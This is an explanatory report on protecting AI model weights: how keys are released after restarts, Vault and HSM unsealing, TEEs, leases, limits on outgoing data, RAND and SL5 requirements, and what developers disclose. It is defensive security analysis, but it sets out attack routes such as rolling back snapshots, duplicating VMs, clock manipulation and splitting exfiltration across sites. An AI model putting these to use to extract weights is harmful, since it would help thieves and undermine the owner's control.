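After a power cut, staff restore the network and the clocks first, since the key service needs the correct time to check expiry dates. The quorum then unlocks the key service. The servers boot and wait while somebody finds out why the power failed and checks the racks. The quorum approves one cold start for the whole cluster instead of giving 1,500 separate approvals, and all 500 servers receive their keys.

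If the human steps take 45 minutes, the 4,000 GPUs lose 3,000 GPU-hours. If every ordinary failure required a 15-minute approval, a training cluster of this size would lose about 420,000 GPU-hours a year. The combined design avoids hundreds of these shorter waits in exchange for a long wait after a rare event.

The approvers should not treat a power cut as proof that the restart is legitimate. In NVIDIA's design for running models on another company's servers, that company can still turn off the machines or block the network, so it can cause a cold start at any time.

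### How HashiCorp Vault unlocks itself

A power cut also stops the key service, which needs a key of its own when it restarts. HashiCorp's Vault, the secrets store whose approval feature was mentioned earlier, supports two ways to supply that key.

Vault encrypts its data with an encryption key, encrypts that key with a *root key*, and encrypts the root key with an *unseal key*. According to HashiCorp's *Seal/Unseal*, Vault always starts *sealed*, able to reach its storage but not decrypt it. By default, Vault splits the unseal key among several people with Shamir's method. They enter their shares one at a time, possibly from different computers, until Vault has enough to rebuild the key. They must repeat this on every server in the cluster, so if three shares are needed, a five-server cluster requires 15 entries. One administrator with full privileges can seal Vault again, which is useful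 during a break-in but also lets a hostile administrator block every restart.

With *auto-unseal*, Vault asks an HSM or a cloud key service to decrypt the root key at start-up.

| | Manual unsealing | Auto-unseal |
|---|---|---|
| Work after a restart | A quorum enters shares on each Vault server | None |
| What Vault needs | Enough key holders | The HSM or cloud service, a connection to it, and a login or PIN |
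| Temporary loss | Vault stays sealed until enough people respond | Vault stays sealed until the service returns |
| Permanent loss | Nobody can decrypt the data if too few shares survive | Nobody can decrypt the data, even from backups |
| What an attacker needs | Enough shares, or altered software that collects them | Vault's storage and its login for the service |

The HashiCorp documentation also warns that if Vault uses a feature called Seal Wrap, it needs the HSM or cloud service the whole time it is running, not only at start-up.

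Auto-unseal comes with *recovery keys*, which a quorum of people holds and uses to authorise sensitive operations. Despite their name, they can't decrypt the root key. A Vault user called Geir learned this after his team lost its key in Google's cloud. In *Unseal using recovery keys after lost GCP KMS unseal key*, he reported that the team entered a full quorum of recovery keys and Vault still failed to unseal. Switching to manual unsealing doesn't help once the old key is lost, because the switch requires it.

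The owner can reduce this risk by setting up a second unlocking service. Vault's paid edition supports two or three at once, and HashiCorp suggests choosing services that are unlikely to fail together, such as two cloud providers. Vault can't combine them with manual unsealing. OpenBao, an open-source offshoot of Vault, has proposed a more flexible version that would accept several methods and start with whichever one works.

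For model weights, manual unsealing is less inconvenient than it looks. If one of five Vault servers restarts at night, the other four keep releasing keys, and the key holders can unseal the fifth in the morning. After a site-wide power cut, the quorum has to meet anyway to approve the cold start. However, altered boot software could steal the key, as it could with any split key that a server rebuilds. An HSM that requires a quorum after losing power avoids this risk because the shares never reach the server. Vault can then unseal automatically while the HSM stays on.

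### How Google ends the chain

Google Cloud describes a longer chain in a 2024 document. Its main key service, Keystore, holds the wrapping keys. A smaller service, Root Keystore, protects Keystore's master key and runs only on dedicated machines. These machines hold Root Keystore's own master key in memory, and a machine that restarts gets it from another that is still running.

This works until every machine in a region stops at once. For that case, Google keeps a backup on secure hardware devices in physical safes, which only a few employees can open. *High Availability in the Internal Google Key Management System (KMS)* (Kanagala, Möller and colleagues, 2018) gives the size of each level: millions of storage systems, tens of thousands of Keystore instances, hundreds of root instances and a few safes. As in the combined design, a single machine restarts automatically, but a total restart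 requires people to step in.

### A key that never leaves its TEE

Google's backup in a safe would break a rule that Pattern Labs and Anthropic derive from RAND's recommendations for SL4 and SL5. Under this rule, the wrapping key never leaves the TEE that generated it. If the TEE holds the key only in memory, a power cut destroys the key and every encrypted copy of the weights becomes unreadable. The owner has three ways to prevent this.

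The TEE can seal the key to its own processor, as a TPM does. The processor derives an encryption key from a secret in the chip and the program's measurement, and can derive the same key again after a restart. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that some TEEs based on virtual machines have no such repeatable source of secret values. Updating the program also changes its measurement, so the new version can't unseal the key that the old version sealed, and the old version must pass the key on before it stops. The host also controls the disk, so it can put back an older sealed file containing a key that the owner meant to destroy.

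Alternatively, a new TEE can get the wrapping key from one that is already running, after passing an attestation check. This resembles Google's method, with an added check of the software. The key leaves its original TEE, but only for another approved one. The TEEs should be at two or more sites with separate power supplies, because the key is lost if they all stop at once.

The third option is to let the wrapping key disappear and encrypt the data key again from another copy. Suppose two sites store the same data key, each under its own wrapping key. After a power cut at the first site, a new TEE there generates a new wrapping key. The second site checks the new TEE's attestation and sends it the 32-byte data key, which the TEE wraps and stores. The first site has to copy the 2 TB of encrypted weights only if it has lost those too.

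| Option | After a site-wide power cut | If the processor breaks | What one forged attestation could give an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealing | The same processor recovers the key | The key is lost | Nothing, because no other machine can request the key |
| Sharing with other TEEs | Works if one elsewhere kept running | Works | The wrapping key, and so every model it protects |
| Encrypting from another copy | Works if another site can still decrypt its copy | Works | The data key for one version of one model |

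Encrypting from another copy is the best choice for an owner with two sites. It keeps each wrapping key inside its TEE, and a forged attestation exposes less than it would if the TEEs shared a wrapping key. The owner can add sealing where the processor supports it, so that recovering from a short power cut doesn't involve the other site. Neither method helps if both sites are destroyed. Because a leading model costs so much to train, most owners will also want a backup outside the TEEs, and a thief will probably target that backup.

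### Recovery keys and emergency access

Anyone who uses a backup of the wrapping key bypasses the attestation policy, the list of machines, the allowance and the quorum, and the key service doesn't record the use. A backup HSM should therefore require its own quorum of people who have no access to the stored weights.

Vault's recovery keys don't unseal anything, but a quorum of them can create a *root token*, a login with full control of a running Vault. An attacker with that token could rewrite the release policy, so the owner should guard recovery keys as closely as the right to edit the policy.

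In a chapter on recovery, Google warns that an insider may make a poor judgement, intend harm, be tricked or be coerced. It recommends the same design measures against insiders as against outsiders with stolen credentials. For emergency access, that means always requiring several people, however senior the person asking.

A second verifier is a safer precaution against verifier failure than an emergency setting that turns attestation off. Such a setting is a bad choice for valuable weights, because the owner can recover from a day offline but not from a theft. If staff use the backup key, the owner should afterwards replace the wrapping key and the data key and make a new backup.

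Emergency access must not depend on the system that has failed. SoBrief's summary of a 2020 book by Heather Adkins and others describes a 2012 outage of Google's internal password manager. Restarting it required a hardware card from a safe, but the combination to the safe was stored in the password manager. Colleagues drilled a safe open and got a card, but the service still didn't start because somebody had inserted the card backwards. A company could make the same mistake by keeping phone numbers in a directory that goes down in the outage, or by using electronic door locks that need the network.

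Drills can find such problems before a real outage. HashiCorp's *Sealing best practices* recommends an unsealing drill every quarter. It also recommends linking each key holder's access to their employment record, so that the company replaces their share when they leave. A contributor to the forum thread *Best Practice for Securely Storing Vault Key Shares and Initial Root Tokens* rehearses twice a year and whenever the key holders change.

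A useful drill starts a test cluster from nothing, with a worthless model and the usual messaging system switched off. The organisers can leave out one approver without warning and time how long the others take to assemble a quorum. They should also open the real safes. Staff can check that a backup device still works, without exposing any weights, by encrypting a short test message under the wrapping key beforehand and having the device decrypt it.

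## Limiting use after the key is released

Every method of key release puts the data key in a server's memory. From then on, the server can run the model without contacting the key service again, whatever reason was given for the restart.

An owner who wants control after the restart has to build it into the approved program or into equipment around the server. The program can require regular permission to keep running. Equipment at the edge of the network can limit how much data leaves, even if an attacker has taken over the program.

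### Leases and repeated attestation

A *lease* is permission to use a key for a limited time. With a one-hour lease, a server might renew every ten minutes:

1. The program starts a timer and sends the key service a renewal request containing a new random number.
2. The key service replies with a nonce, and the program returns fresh attestation evidence that includes it.
3. The key service checks the evidence against the current release policy, which the owner may have changed since the last renewal.
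4. If the evidence passes, the key service signs a one-hour renewal that contains the program's random number.
5. The program counts the hour from the start of its timer. If the hour ends without another renewal, it stops answering requests and erases the data key and the weights.

The host relays these messages, so without the random number, a hostile host could keep replaying an old renewal. It could also extend the lease by holding back the reply if the program counted the hour from the reply's arrival.

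A longer lease makes the servers less dependent on the key service, but it also delays the effect of a refusal.

| Lease | Time between renewals | Longest use after the owner withdraws permission | Key-service outage that every server can survive | Renewals a day for 500 servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 50 minutes | 72,000 |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 24 hours | 23 hours | 12,000 |
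| 7 days | 1 day | 7 days | 6 days | 500 |

For servers in the owner's building, 24 hours between renewals is reasonable, because staff can repair a broken key service in the morning and switch off a suspicious server by hand. The owner can't do that on another company's servers, so an hour is safer. In both cases renewals have to be automated, since no quorum could approve 12,000 requests a day.

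Repeated attestation works well for enforcing policy changes. If the owner removes a machine or an old software image from the approved list, the next renewal fails. But attestation is poor at detecting a break-in because it measures the software that the server loaded. A program that a malicious prompt has taken over will still produce the correct hash.

### Why a refused renewal does not erase the key

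The key service cannot delete the data key from a server's memory. A refusal works only because the approved program contains code that stops the model and erases the key. An attacker who controls the program can skip that code. If the attacker has already sent the key to another computer, they still have a copy after the server erases the original.

The program has to overwrite both the key and the decrypted weights in the accelerator's memory, because the model can run without the key as long as those weights remain there.

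A hostile host can also pause the confidential VM shortly before the lease ends. The program can't erase the weights during the pause, so they stay in memory, protected by the hardware, for as long as the host keeps the VM paused. When the VM resumes, the program should check its timer before answering another request.

### Limiting the number of running copies

One suggested rule for clusters is to release a key to a spare server only when another server has stopped. The key service then needs reliable evidence that a server has stopped. A message from the host is poor evidence, because an employee could report a working server as broken and start a second one.

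Leases give better evidence of how many copies are running. If the owner allows 500 copies, the key service counts the unexpired leases and refuses a request for a 501st. A crashed server stops renewing its lease, and its place becomes free when the lease runs out. With a 24-hour lease, a replacement could wait almost a day, so the owner should allow a few more copies than the cluster normally runs.

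An attacker might get around the count by duplicating a running virtual machine along with its lease. On ordinary hardware, the host can save the machine's memory and start it twice. A confidential VM that works as intended should prevent this. The key service can also detect duplication if each renewal carries a number that goes up by one. If both machines try to renew with number 42, the second request repeats a used number, and the service can refuse both machines until someone investigates. A duplicate that never tries to renew can still run until the lease ends.

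The count includes only copies that request leases. A thief with readable weights can run any number of others.

### Binding a key to a customer, site or purpose

An owner with several customers can encrypt the weights with a different data key for each one. A customer's key then opens only that customer's file, and the owner can withdraw it without affecting the other customers. But every file contains the same weights, so one leaked unencrypted copy exposes the model that all the customers use.

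More specific restrictions need a signed licence that the approved program reads:

```
Licence number:   12
Model:            M, version 4
Customer:         Hospital A
Machines:         processors on list 17
Users:            accounts certified by Hospital A
Allowed:          answering prompts
Not allowed:      fine-tuning, exporting weights
Lease:            24 hours
```

The key service checks the model, customer and machines before it releases the key. The approved program then has to enforce the licence's other terms. The owner's signature prevents the host from editing the licence, and the licence number lets the program reject an older licence with looser terms, as long as each renewal includes the current number.

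Binding a key to a site is harder because attestation identifies a processor but not its location. Moving a server normally means switching it off, so it needs the key again when it restarts. The owner can therefore also require a share of the key from a Tang server that only machines in the same building can reach.

Purpose is the hardest limit to enforce. Approvers can check the stated purpose when the server starts, but no hardware measures what a prompt is for. The licence helps against the employee who starts a spare server at night, because the program will reject the outside client's accounts, but the employee can still type in the client's questions from their own account.

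### Revocation, old snapshots and false clocks

The owner may want to revoke a machine, a software image, a customer or a version of the model. A revocation takes effect when a server next contacts the key service. Without leases, a server that never restarts may never contact the service again, in which case revocation has no effect on it.

The next table shows what can go wrong with each limit. Here, a snapshot is a saved state of a virtual machine or of the key service's records.

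| Limit | What enforces it | Key service offline | Old snapshot restored | False clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lease | The approved program | Servers run until their leases end, then stop | A restored server may treat an expired lease as current | A slow clock on the server extends the lease, and a fast one stops the server early |
| Copy limit | The key service | No new copies start | The service may miss recent leases and allow too many copies | A fast clock in the key service frees places too early |
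| Customer, site or purpose | The key service at release, then the approved program | The current licence applies until the lease ends | An older licence may come back into force | An expired licence may still work |
| Revocation | The key service, then the approved program when the lease ends | Revoked servers continue until their leases end | Recent revocations disappear, and revoked machines can get keys again | A slow clock on the server delays the effect |

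Restoring the key service is the most dangerous case because staff can reverse a revocation by accident. If they repair a failed disk from yesterday's backup, a machine that the owner revoked this morning returns to the approved list. The owner should keep a numbered copy of the revocation list on a separate system, and the restored service should refuse every request until a quorum has confirmed the latest number. It should then wait one full lease period before allowing new copies. By then, every older lease will have ended or been renewed, so the count will be complete again.

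For the servers, the main problem is getting the time from a trustworthy source, because a hostile administrator can keep a lease from expiring by setting the host's clock back. Some confidential VMs have a processor timer that the host can't change, and the approved program should use it. Without one, the program has to request signed time from a trusted server often and stop running if the replies stop.

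### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, has published an open specification that combines attestation with renewable permission. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), the specification is meant for developers whose customers insist on running valuable models on infrastructure the customers control. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, says it "protects the model from the customer".

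In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique describes a design in which a manifest identifies the weights and carries a release policy. Both the model's builder and a *custodian*, who runs the key service, sign the policy. It lists the approved software measurements and the hardware evidence that a server must supply. The key service accepts only a manifest whose identity it has already stored. Otherwise, a requester could write, sign and present a looser policy.

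Key release follows much the same steps as the attestation sequence described earlier, and the key is encrypted for the program that supplied the evidence. The program must then renew its permission on schedule. If it misses a renewal, the specification requires it to stop serving the model and wipe its key.

That last requirement is the furthest from ready. The specification has not reached version 1.0, and OPAQUE supplies the software as a developer preview in Python. Siddique warns that a change of status in a Python program doesn't prove the key has left memory. Python can leave old copies of data there until it reuses the space. Operators also have to connect the renewal rule to their own serving software and find a suitable time source.

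The public tests cover the logic but little of the hardware. All 91 pass, but they use artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic check of GPU evidence. Siddique calls them a self-test, not an independent certification. According to Help Net Security, the public example runs the key service and the model's program in one ordinary Python process with a placeholder key.

OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in two commercial clouds. This is better evidence that the release step works, though it is the company's own account and doesn't show a large model being erased after a missed renewal. An owner could adopt the manifest format now, but should test the expiry step on the real serving system before relying on it.

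### Limits built into the weights

A limit on use would have to be built into the weights to keep working after they are stolen. In *Reclaiming “Open AI”*, Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) argue that a model can be openly accessible and still earn money for its owner and remain "loyal" to them. Whether such a model can be built securely is a separate question.

TaylorMLP is a scheme that publishes a mathematically altered version of a model's weights. Anyone can run the altered version, but it is up to eight times slower than the original, which is meant to discourage large-scale abuse. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang et al., 2025) describes a way to extract the original weights from the published ones, which lets an attacker run the model at full speed. The paper also notes that the security of such schemes generally rests on informal arguments,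 without a proof that links it to a well-studied hard problem. For now, altered weights aren't a reliable substitute for keeping the real ones in a TEE.

### Allowing only signed code

None of the release methods protects the weights once an attacker has used a malicious prompt to run code inside the approved program. NVIDIA's summary of its confidential container design also treats application vulnerabilities as out of scope. The SL5 draft from Thiergart and colleagues adds two barriers for this situation.

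The draft places every system that needs readable weights in a *Weight Enclave*, an isolated network inside a single facility. Unlike a TEE enclave, it is a group of machines. Software can run there only after the organisation has tested and signed it. The accelerators must also check signatures, including those on the small programs that perform individual model operations. An intruder who got in through a prompt then could not install a tool to pack up the weights and send them out.

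The rule's gaps depend on what the owner signs. If the signed software includes a Python interpreter or a command line, an intruder can give it new instructions without installing a new program. The owner should leave such tools out of the image or make them accept only signed scripts. An intruder can also misuse functions the signed software already has. Siddique notes that an approved program that can export its weights can still do so after attestation. A hostile host could also combine permitted operations, as described earlier.

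Servers can check signatures while the key service is offline, because they need only the owner's public key. But they also need an up-to-date list of withdrawn versions to block an old signed program with a known flaw, and restoring an old snapshot could bring back an old list.

### Limiting outgoing data

The draft's other barrier is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the enclave. Its advantage is that it works even if nobody notices the attack. The time needed to send out a model is:

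time = 8 × size in bytes / rate in bits per second

For 2 TB at 1 Mbit/s, this gives 8 × 2 × 10¹² / 10⁶ = 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 185 days. Thiergart and colleagues leave the owner to choose a rate based on the size of the model and the expected attackers. The second column of times is for a thief who first compresses the weights to 4 bits each.

| Outgoing limit | 2 TB of weights | 500 GB compressed version |
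|---|---|---|
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 46 days |
| 10 Mbit/s | 19 days | 4.6 days |
| 100 Mbit/s | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |

At 1 Mbit/s, the defenders have months to discover the intruder, but at 100 Mbit/s, a theft could begin on Friday evening and finish before anyone returns on Monday. Compressing the weights cuts these times to a quarter, so the owner should set the rate based on the size of the smallest version worth stealing.

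The limit depends on the model's normal outputs being much smaller than its weights. A token of English text is about 4 bytes, so 1 Mbit/s carries roughly 31,000 tokens per second. That would serve about 600 people at once at 50 tokens per second each, which may be enough for a company's own researchers. But a public service that produced a trillion tokens a day would send out 4 TB of text, twice the size of the weights. No useful limit could distinguish a theft from that traffic by volume alone, and according to the draft, such an owner needs other controls.

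Owners can stay within a low limit by sending less data. The draft suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combining results before sending them out, and moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. The limit applies only to outgoing data, so it doesn't slow the loading of weights after a restart.

An attacker who controls ten enclaves holding the same model, for example, could still cut the wait from 185 days to about 19 by having each one send a different tenth of it. The owner has to account for all the copies when setting the rate.

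The data key is harder to protect with a bandwidth limit than the weights are, because its 32 bytes can leave in about a quarter of a millisecond at 1 Mbit/s. The limit therefore protects the model only if every file encrypted with that key also stays inside the enclave. If the owner imports weights from outside, they should re-encrypt them with a new data key on arrival. The program can also erase the data key once the weights are in accelerator memory, but it will then need the key released again if it crashes.

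The device that enforces the limit should be separate from the servers, so that an intruder with full control of a server can't change the limit. If the device fails, it should block all traffic. Someone could reset a monthly allowance by restoring an old snapshot of its stored records, whereas a simple rate limit has no stored records to roll back. The draft requires anyone moving more data than the limit allows to physically transport it on encrypted disks, which then need guarding as carefully as the network.

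### Misuse through legitimate access

A person with a valid login can misuse a model without having the key or the weights. Leases would not have stopped the group that accessed Claude Mythos Preview, because an approved server renews its lease no matter who is sending the prompts.

The owner keeps more control than after a theft. A user who only sends prompts can try to get around the safeguards but can't delete them. The owner can also close that user's account without waiting for a lease to end or stopping the server for everyone else.

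Even a strict limit on outgoing data does not prevent distillation, which needs only the model's answers. A rival might want ten million answers of 500 tokens each to train its own model, which would come to about 20 GB, or 1% of the size of the weights. At 1 Mbit/s, sending the answers would take under two days, while sending the weights would take six months. Thiergart and colleagues therefore count a model's outputs, as well as its weights, among the assets to protect. Yang and colleagues had to restrict the attacker's computing budget in one of their security definitions, because an attacker with enough computing power could always distil a faster model from the released one.

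Limits on each account work better here than limits on the key. If the owner allows one million tokens per account per day, collecting those ten million answers takes 5,000 days with one account, but only 50 days with a hundred fake accounts. The owner therefore has to verify customers' identities and look for groups of accounts that send similar prompts. The serving program or the login system in front of it has to run these checks, because the key service never receives prompts.

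## What security standards require and developers disclose

The most detailed public guides to securing model weights are RAND's 2024 report and the SL5 Task Force's draft standard. They cover where to store keys, who may approve access and what a server must prove about itself. These rules favour some methods of releasing the key after a restart over others, but neither guide settles whether a machine or a person should release it.

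### RAND's requirements on keys and approval

RAND offers its benchmarks as rough minimums, not as a certification standard. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 also needs everything listed for SL1 to SL3.

| Level | Encryption and keys | Control by several people |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | At least 256-bit encryption in storage, with all keys in a key service | No specific rule for using keys |
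| SL3 | Weights and keys on machines not shared with other organisations | At least two people approve updates to sensitive code, and several approve each new full copy of the weights |
| SL4 | A key generated inside a TEE and stored only there, when confidential computing is available | Nobody can reach the hardware alone or in a pair without further approval |
| SL5 | Weights in an isolated network or a specialised HSM-like device, with no way to recover lost keys | Nobody works on the system alone |

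RAND's closest requirement to a rule on restarts is at SL2, where decryption keys must "require authentication". Its example is a key generated from a password, another authentication device or both. A password would require a person at each restart, but RAND doesn't say that a person must be present, and an owner could argue that a chip in the server is also an authentication device.

At SL3, several people, including an executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve every deliberate copy of the full weights and fix the number of copies in advance. RAND's examples of such copying are setting up a new data centre and duplicating a production model. Restarting a server that already ran the model probably doesn't count as making a copy. Starting a spare is less clear, because it puts readable weights on a machine that had none. The allowance described earlier, in which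 a quorum approves a limited number of automatic releases, would be a sensible way to comply without requiring someone to approve each spare as it starts.

SL3 also includes rules that would limit what a compromised key-service administrator could do. RAND treats any configuration file that affects the system's security as sensitive, which would include a release policy. Security staff must review changes to such files before they take effect. At least two people must approve each update to sensitive code, and RAND warns against ways around this, such as a "force submit" option or direct access to the files. If an owner applied these rules to the key service, an attacker with a stolen administrator account could no longer release the key with a single edit.

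RAND would let at most 20 people make copies of the weights. Some experts it interviewed thought weights couldn't be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a large reduction was unnecessary or impractical.

### Why RAND's SL4 rule makes restarts difficult

Experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was important, although RAND judged in mid-2024 that it wasn't ready for production. At SL4, RAND requires the TEE to resist physical attacks, which GPU TEEs did not do at the time, and to run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's response. The key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the TEE and never stored outside it.

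Taken literally, the last condition applies to the data key. A key service that sends the data key to a restarted server would violate this condition, no matter how carefully it checked the server first. Each TEE would also need its own encrypted copy of the model, which for 500 servers and a 2 TB model would take 1,000 TB of storage. If a power cut erased a TEE's key, the TEE would have to get the weights again from somewhere else.

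Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reading, which keeps the wrapping key inside the TEE, is more practical. It also deserves some weight because Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs co-wrote the RAND report. Still, an owner who follows this reading should not claim to meet the literal wording of SL4.

SL5 goes further, and one of RAND's two options for it is a device like an HSM that holds the weights as well as the keys. The device could run and fine-tune the model but not output the weights. If it kept its contents without power, it could restart without an outside key service. RAND knows of no such device and leaves open whether one could copy its weights to another, which would matter whenever a device broke. RAND also asks for an enclosure that meets "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", apparently by mistake, since that US standard for cryptographic devices has only four levels.

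SL5 has an "irrecoverable key policy", under which an owner who loses a password or security key permanently loses the data, with no process for requesting another way to access it. Google's backup keys in safes, described earlier, would be hard to reconcile with this policy. RAND accepts the risk because at SL5 it ranks the security of the weights well above keeping the system available. An owner could reduce the risk of losing the model by keeping it on several independent devices, if the rules allowed copying between them.

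### Counting independent layers

RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer must remain secure even if an attacker has defeated all the others. Testers examine the layers separately and count the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system.

Under this definition, attestation and a quorum do not always count as two layers. If attestation fails, a quorum does not stop a hostile host administrator from reading the weights, and attestation cannot make up for a failed quorum when an employee starts an approved spare server at night. Combining the checks is worthwhile because each covers the other's gaps, but a company that counted them as two layers against either attacker would overstate its protection.

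### The status of the SL5 draft

The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force says it wants American AI companies to be able to reach SL5 within three to six months of deciding to do so. It plans to deliver a standard and prototypes of new security measures. Without such work, it expects companies to automate AI research before they reach SL5.

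The draft appeared in March 2026 as version 0.1. In a web edition, *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) list an update on June 4, 2026, still numbered 0.1. They expect significant changes as companies and governments comment.

The draft is also deliberately incomplete. The requirements it adds to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, cover only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and new chip features. Thiergart and colleagues point out that SL5 needs many other controls, including most of those in existing high-security standards. A company could therefore meet every requirement in the draft and still fall well short of SL5.

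### What the draft requires for keys and start-up

Its three provisions that matter most for key release apply to "covered models", frontier models that pass capability thresholds the company itself sets.

| Provision | Requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2), dual authorization | Two authorised people approve certain operations | Whether a restart is one of those operations |
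| SC-28(3), cryptographic keys | Accelerators store their keys in a secure element that the host can't access | Where the key service stores its wrapping keys |
| SI-7(9), boot verification | Accelerators verify their start-up and store measurements for attestation | Whether the release of a key depends on the result |

**Dual authorization.** The company chooses which operations two people must approve, "with emphasis on" those involving covered models or the keys that protect them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian with the highest of the draft's five staff clearances. The task force's rules for that clearance include interviews with references, intensive monitoring and a new screening every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues consider a second person particularly important because a private company can't vet its staff as thoroughly as a government can.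 NIST's accompanying text suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion.

The company may enforce the rule with either split keys or an approval system. An approval system that controls access to a hardware security module (HSM) is safer at a restart, because altered boot software could copy a split key once the server reassembles it.

NIST's original text gives a TPM as an example of protected key storage. The draft is stricter and requires the secure element to be part of the accelerator. The secure element also holds an identity key built in during manufacture. Thiergart and colleagues call this key "unforgeable", which is optimistic after the BadFuse attack on AMD's processors, so an owner should be ready to withdraw an accelerator model from the approved list.

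**Verified boot.** Accelerators must accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, even if an attacker controls the host. They must also be able to prove their identity and firmware to a remote party before that party sends sensitive data. A key service makes the same kind of check in NVIDIA's release protocol, although the draft doesn't require the key service to do so. For other parts of the server, the draft relies on existing standards.

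No other provision specifies how to release a key after a restart. A company could comply by having two people approve every release, or by requiring two people only for changes to the release policy and letting attested servers get their keys automatically. Unlike RAND at SL5, the draft lists availability as a goal as well as confidentiality and integrity, so it gives no general reason to prefer the slower method of having people approve every release.

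### How an isolated network changes a restart

The draft's network rules may affect restarts more than its rules on keys. The SL5 network cannot connect to the outside world, so a restarting server can't use a public cloud's key service or a chip maker's online attestation check. The owner has to run both inside the network and bring in new reference values by hand or through a controlled transfer.

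Approvers can't sign from home, because people can reach the network only from "Red Zones", which are shielded rooms with guarded entrances and no wireless devices. The room could be in a different city from the server, since the network may connect several sites. For servers to get approval at any hour, an on-duty rota would have to keep people in these rooms day and night.

At least two people with the highest clearance must be present whenever anyone works unescorted in a Red Zone. Asking the pair on duty to approve restarts would add little delay, but they are also the people best placed to attach a probe to a server and then cut its power, so at least one approver should work at a different site.

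The draft also complicates recovery from a second site because it prohibits direct network links between Weight Enclaves, the isolated areas that hold readable weights. If a site lost its keys, a request to another enclave for the data key would have to go through the wider SL5 network, or someone would have to carry the encrypted key over on physical media.

### Government guidance on HSMs

In April 2024, the US National Security Agency published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations to encrypt stored weights and keep the encryption keys in a hardware security module (HSM), which decrypts on request. It doesn't specify whether a server or a person should make the request.

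The guidance also suggests isolating the weights, for example in a protected vault, a separate restricted network or an HSM. An HSM is unrealistic for a large model, because ordinary HSMs are built to hold keys, not terabytes of data. The guidance is voluntary and much less demanding than RAND's SL4. It is aimed at organisations that deploy AI systems developed by others, so it is a reasonable baseline for a customer running a model on its own servers.

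### What AI companies disclose

AI companies have published less about how they manage their own keys than researchers have about possible designs. The table groups some of the companies' statements by whether they describe a measure in use, a target or research.

| Company | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two people authorise access to model weights | Deployed, according to its May 2025 announcement |
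| Anthropic | Weights decrypted inside attested TEEs | Research, in its 2025 design paper with Pattern Labs |
| OpenAI | Several people approve access to stored research weights | Deployed, according to its June 2024 account |
| OpenAI | Weights stay encrypted until they reach an attested GPU | Research goal, set out in May 2024 |
| Google | Protection matched to RAND's levels for models with certain dangerous capabilities | Planned, as a recommendation in its 2025 safety framework |

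Anthropic made the statement when it activated its "ASL-3" protections, a set of safeguards for more dangerous models. The company said it had more than 100 security controls, including early limits on outgoing data. It didn't explain in the announcement whether two-person authorisation covers only employees who want access to the weights or also servers that load them. The first is more likely, since a busy serving cluster can restart dozens of times a day. The TEE paper is a design study and doesn't establish how Anthropic runs Claude.

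OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024) covers the systems the company uses to develop models. It mentions key management services that give secrets only to authorised users and programs. This is compatible with releasing keys automatically, but the document doesn't describe what happens after a restart. It is more than two years old, and OpenAI may have changed its methods since.

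Google has described its key service in much more detail, including what happens when a whole region stops. RAND names Google's Keystore as an example of a suitable key service at SL2. But Google's description covers its storage systems in general and doesn't show how the company protects the weights of its Gemini models.

None of these company statements includes an outside test of who can obtain the key to a model. The Anthropic and OpenAI statements also don't describe how a server gets its key after a power cut. Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret, but they would tell an attacker little by disclosing whether machines can release keys without human involvement and whether one administrator can change that rule.

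Taking part in the SL5 project isn't evidence of compliance either. Thiergart and colleagues thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI by name, but add that the contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

### The dispute over cloud providers' staff

Anthropic runs Claude in data centres owned by other companies, which led to a public dispute in late 2025. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in a post there that Anthropic was probably breaking the commitment in its ASL-3 security standard to protect against corporate espionage teams. He said that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had physical access to machines that processed readable Claude weights, so a senior executive at one of them could order staff to extract the weights.

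Jason Clinton of Anthropic's security team replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models, including cloud platforms, and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships.

The two sides disagree partly about what the standard covers. Shortly before activating ASL-3 in May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers it promised to stop. An attack by a cloud provider's engineers could fall outside that promise if they count as insiders, but it falls inside if they count as a rival company's espionage team. Clinton's reply doesn't settle this, because it gives no details of the protections.

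Habryka's technical concern is well founded. Chip makers exclude physical attacks from the guarantees of their TEEs, so even confidential computing wouldn't reliably stop a data-centre owner determined to steal a model. RAND's rules also support the concern. At SL3, no outside service may have access to the weights. At SL4, the owner's hardware needs at least a separate room, and RAND doubts that standard cloud services can meet its isolation requirements. Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on contracts, monitoring and physical controls that neither side has published, so an exploitable weakness doesn't prove that it did.

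An outside test could answer much of the question. RAND recommends giving an expert team the system's design, its code and an employee's credentials, and paying it to try to steal the weights. For a model in a rented data centre, the team should also get the access of a cloud administrator and a maintenance technician, and should try to obtain the key by forcing a restart. The company could publish the test's scope and result without revealing how the attacks worked.

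The SL5 draft doesn't yet require this kind of independence. A company's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify its secure facilities. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance.
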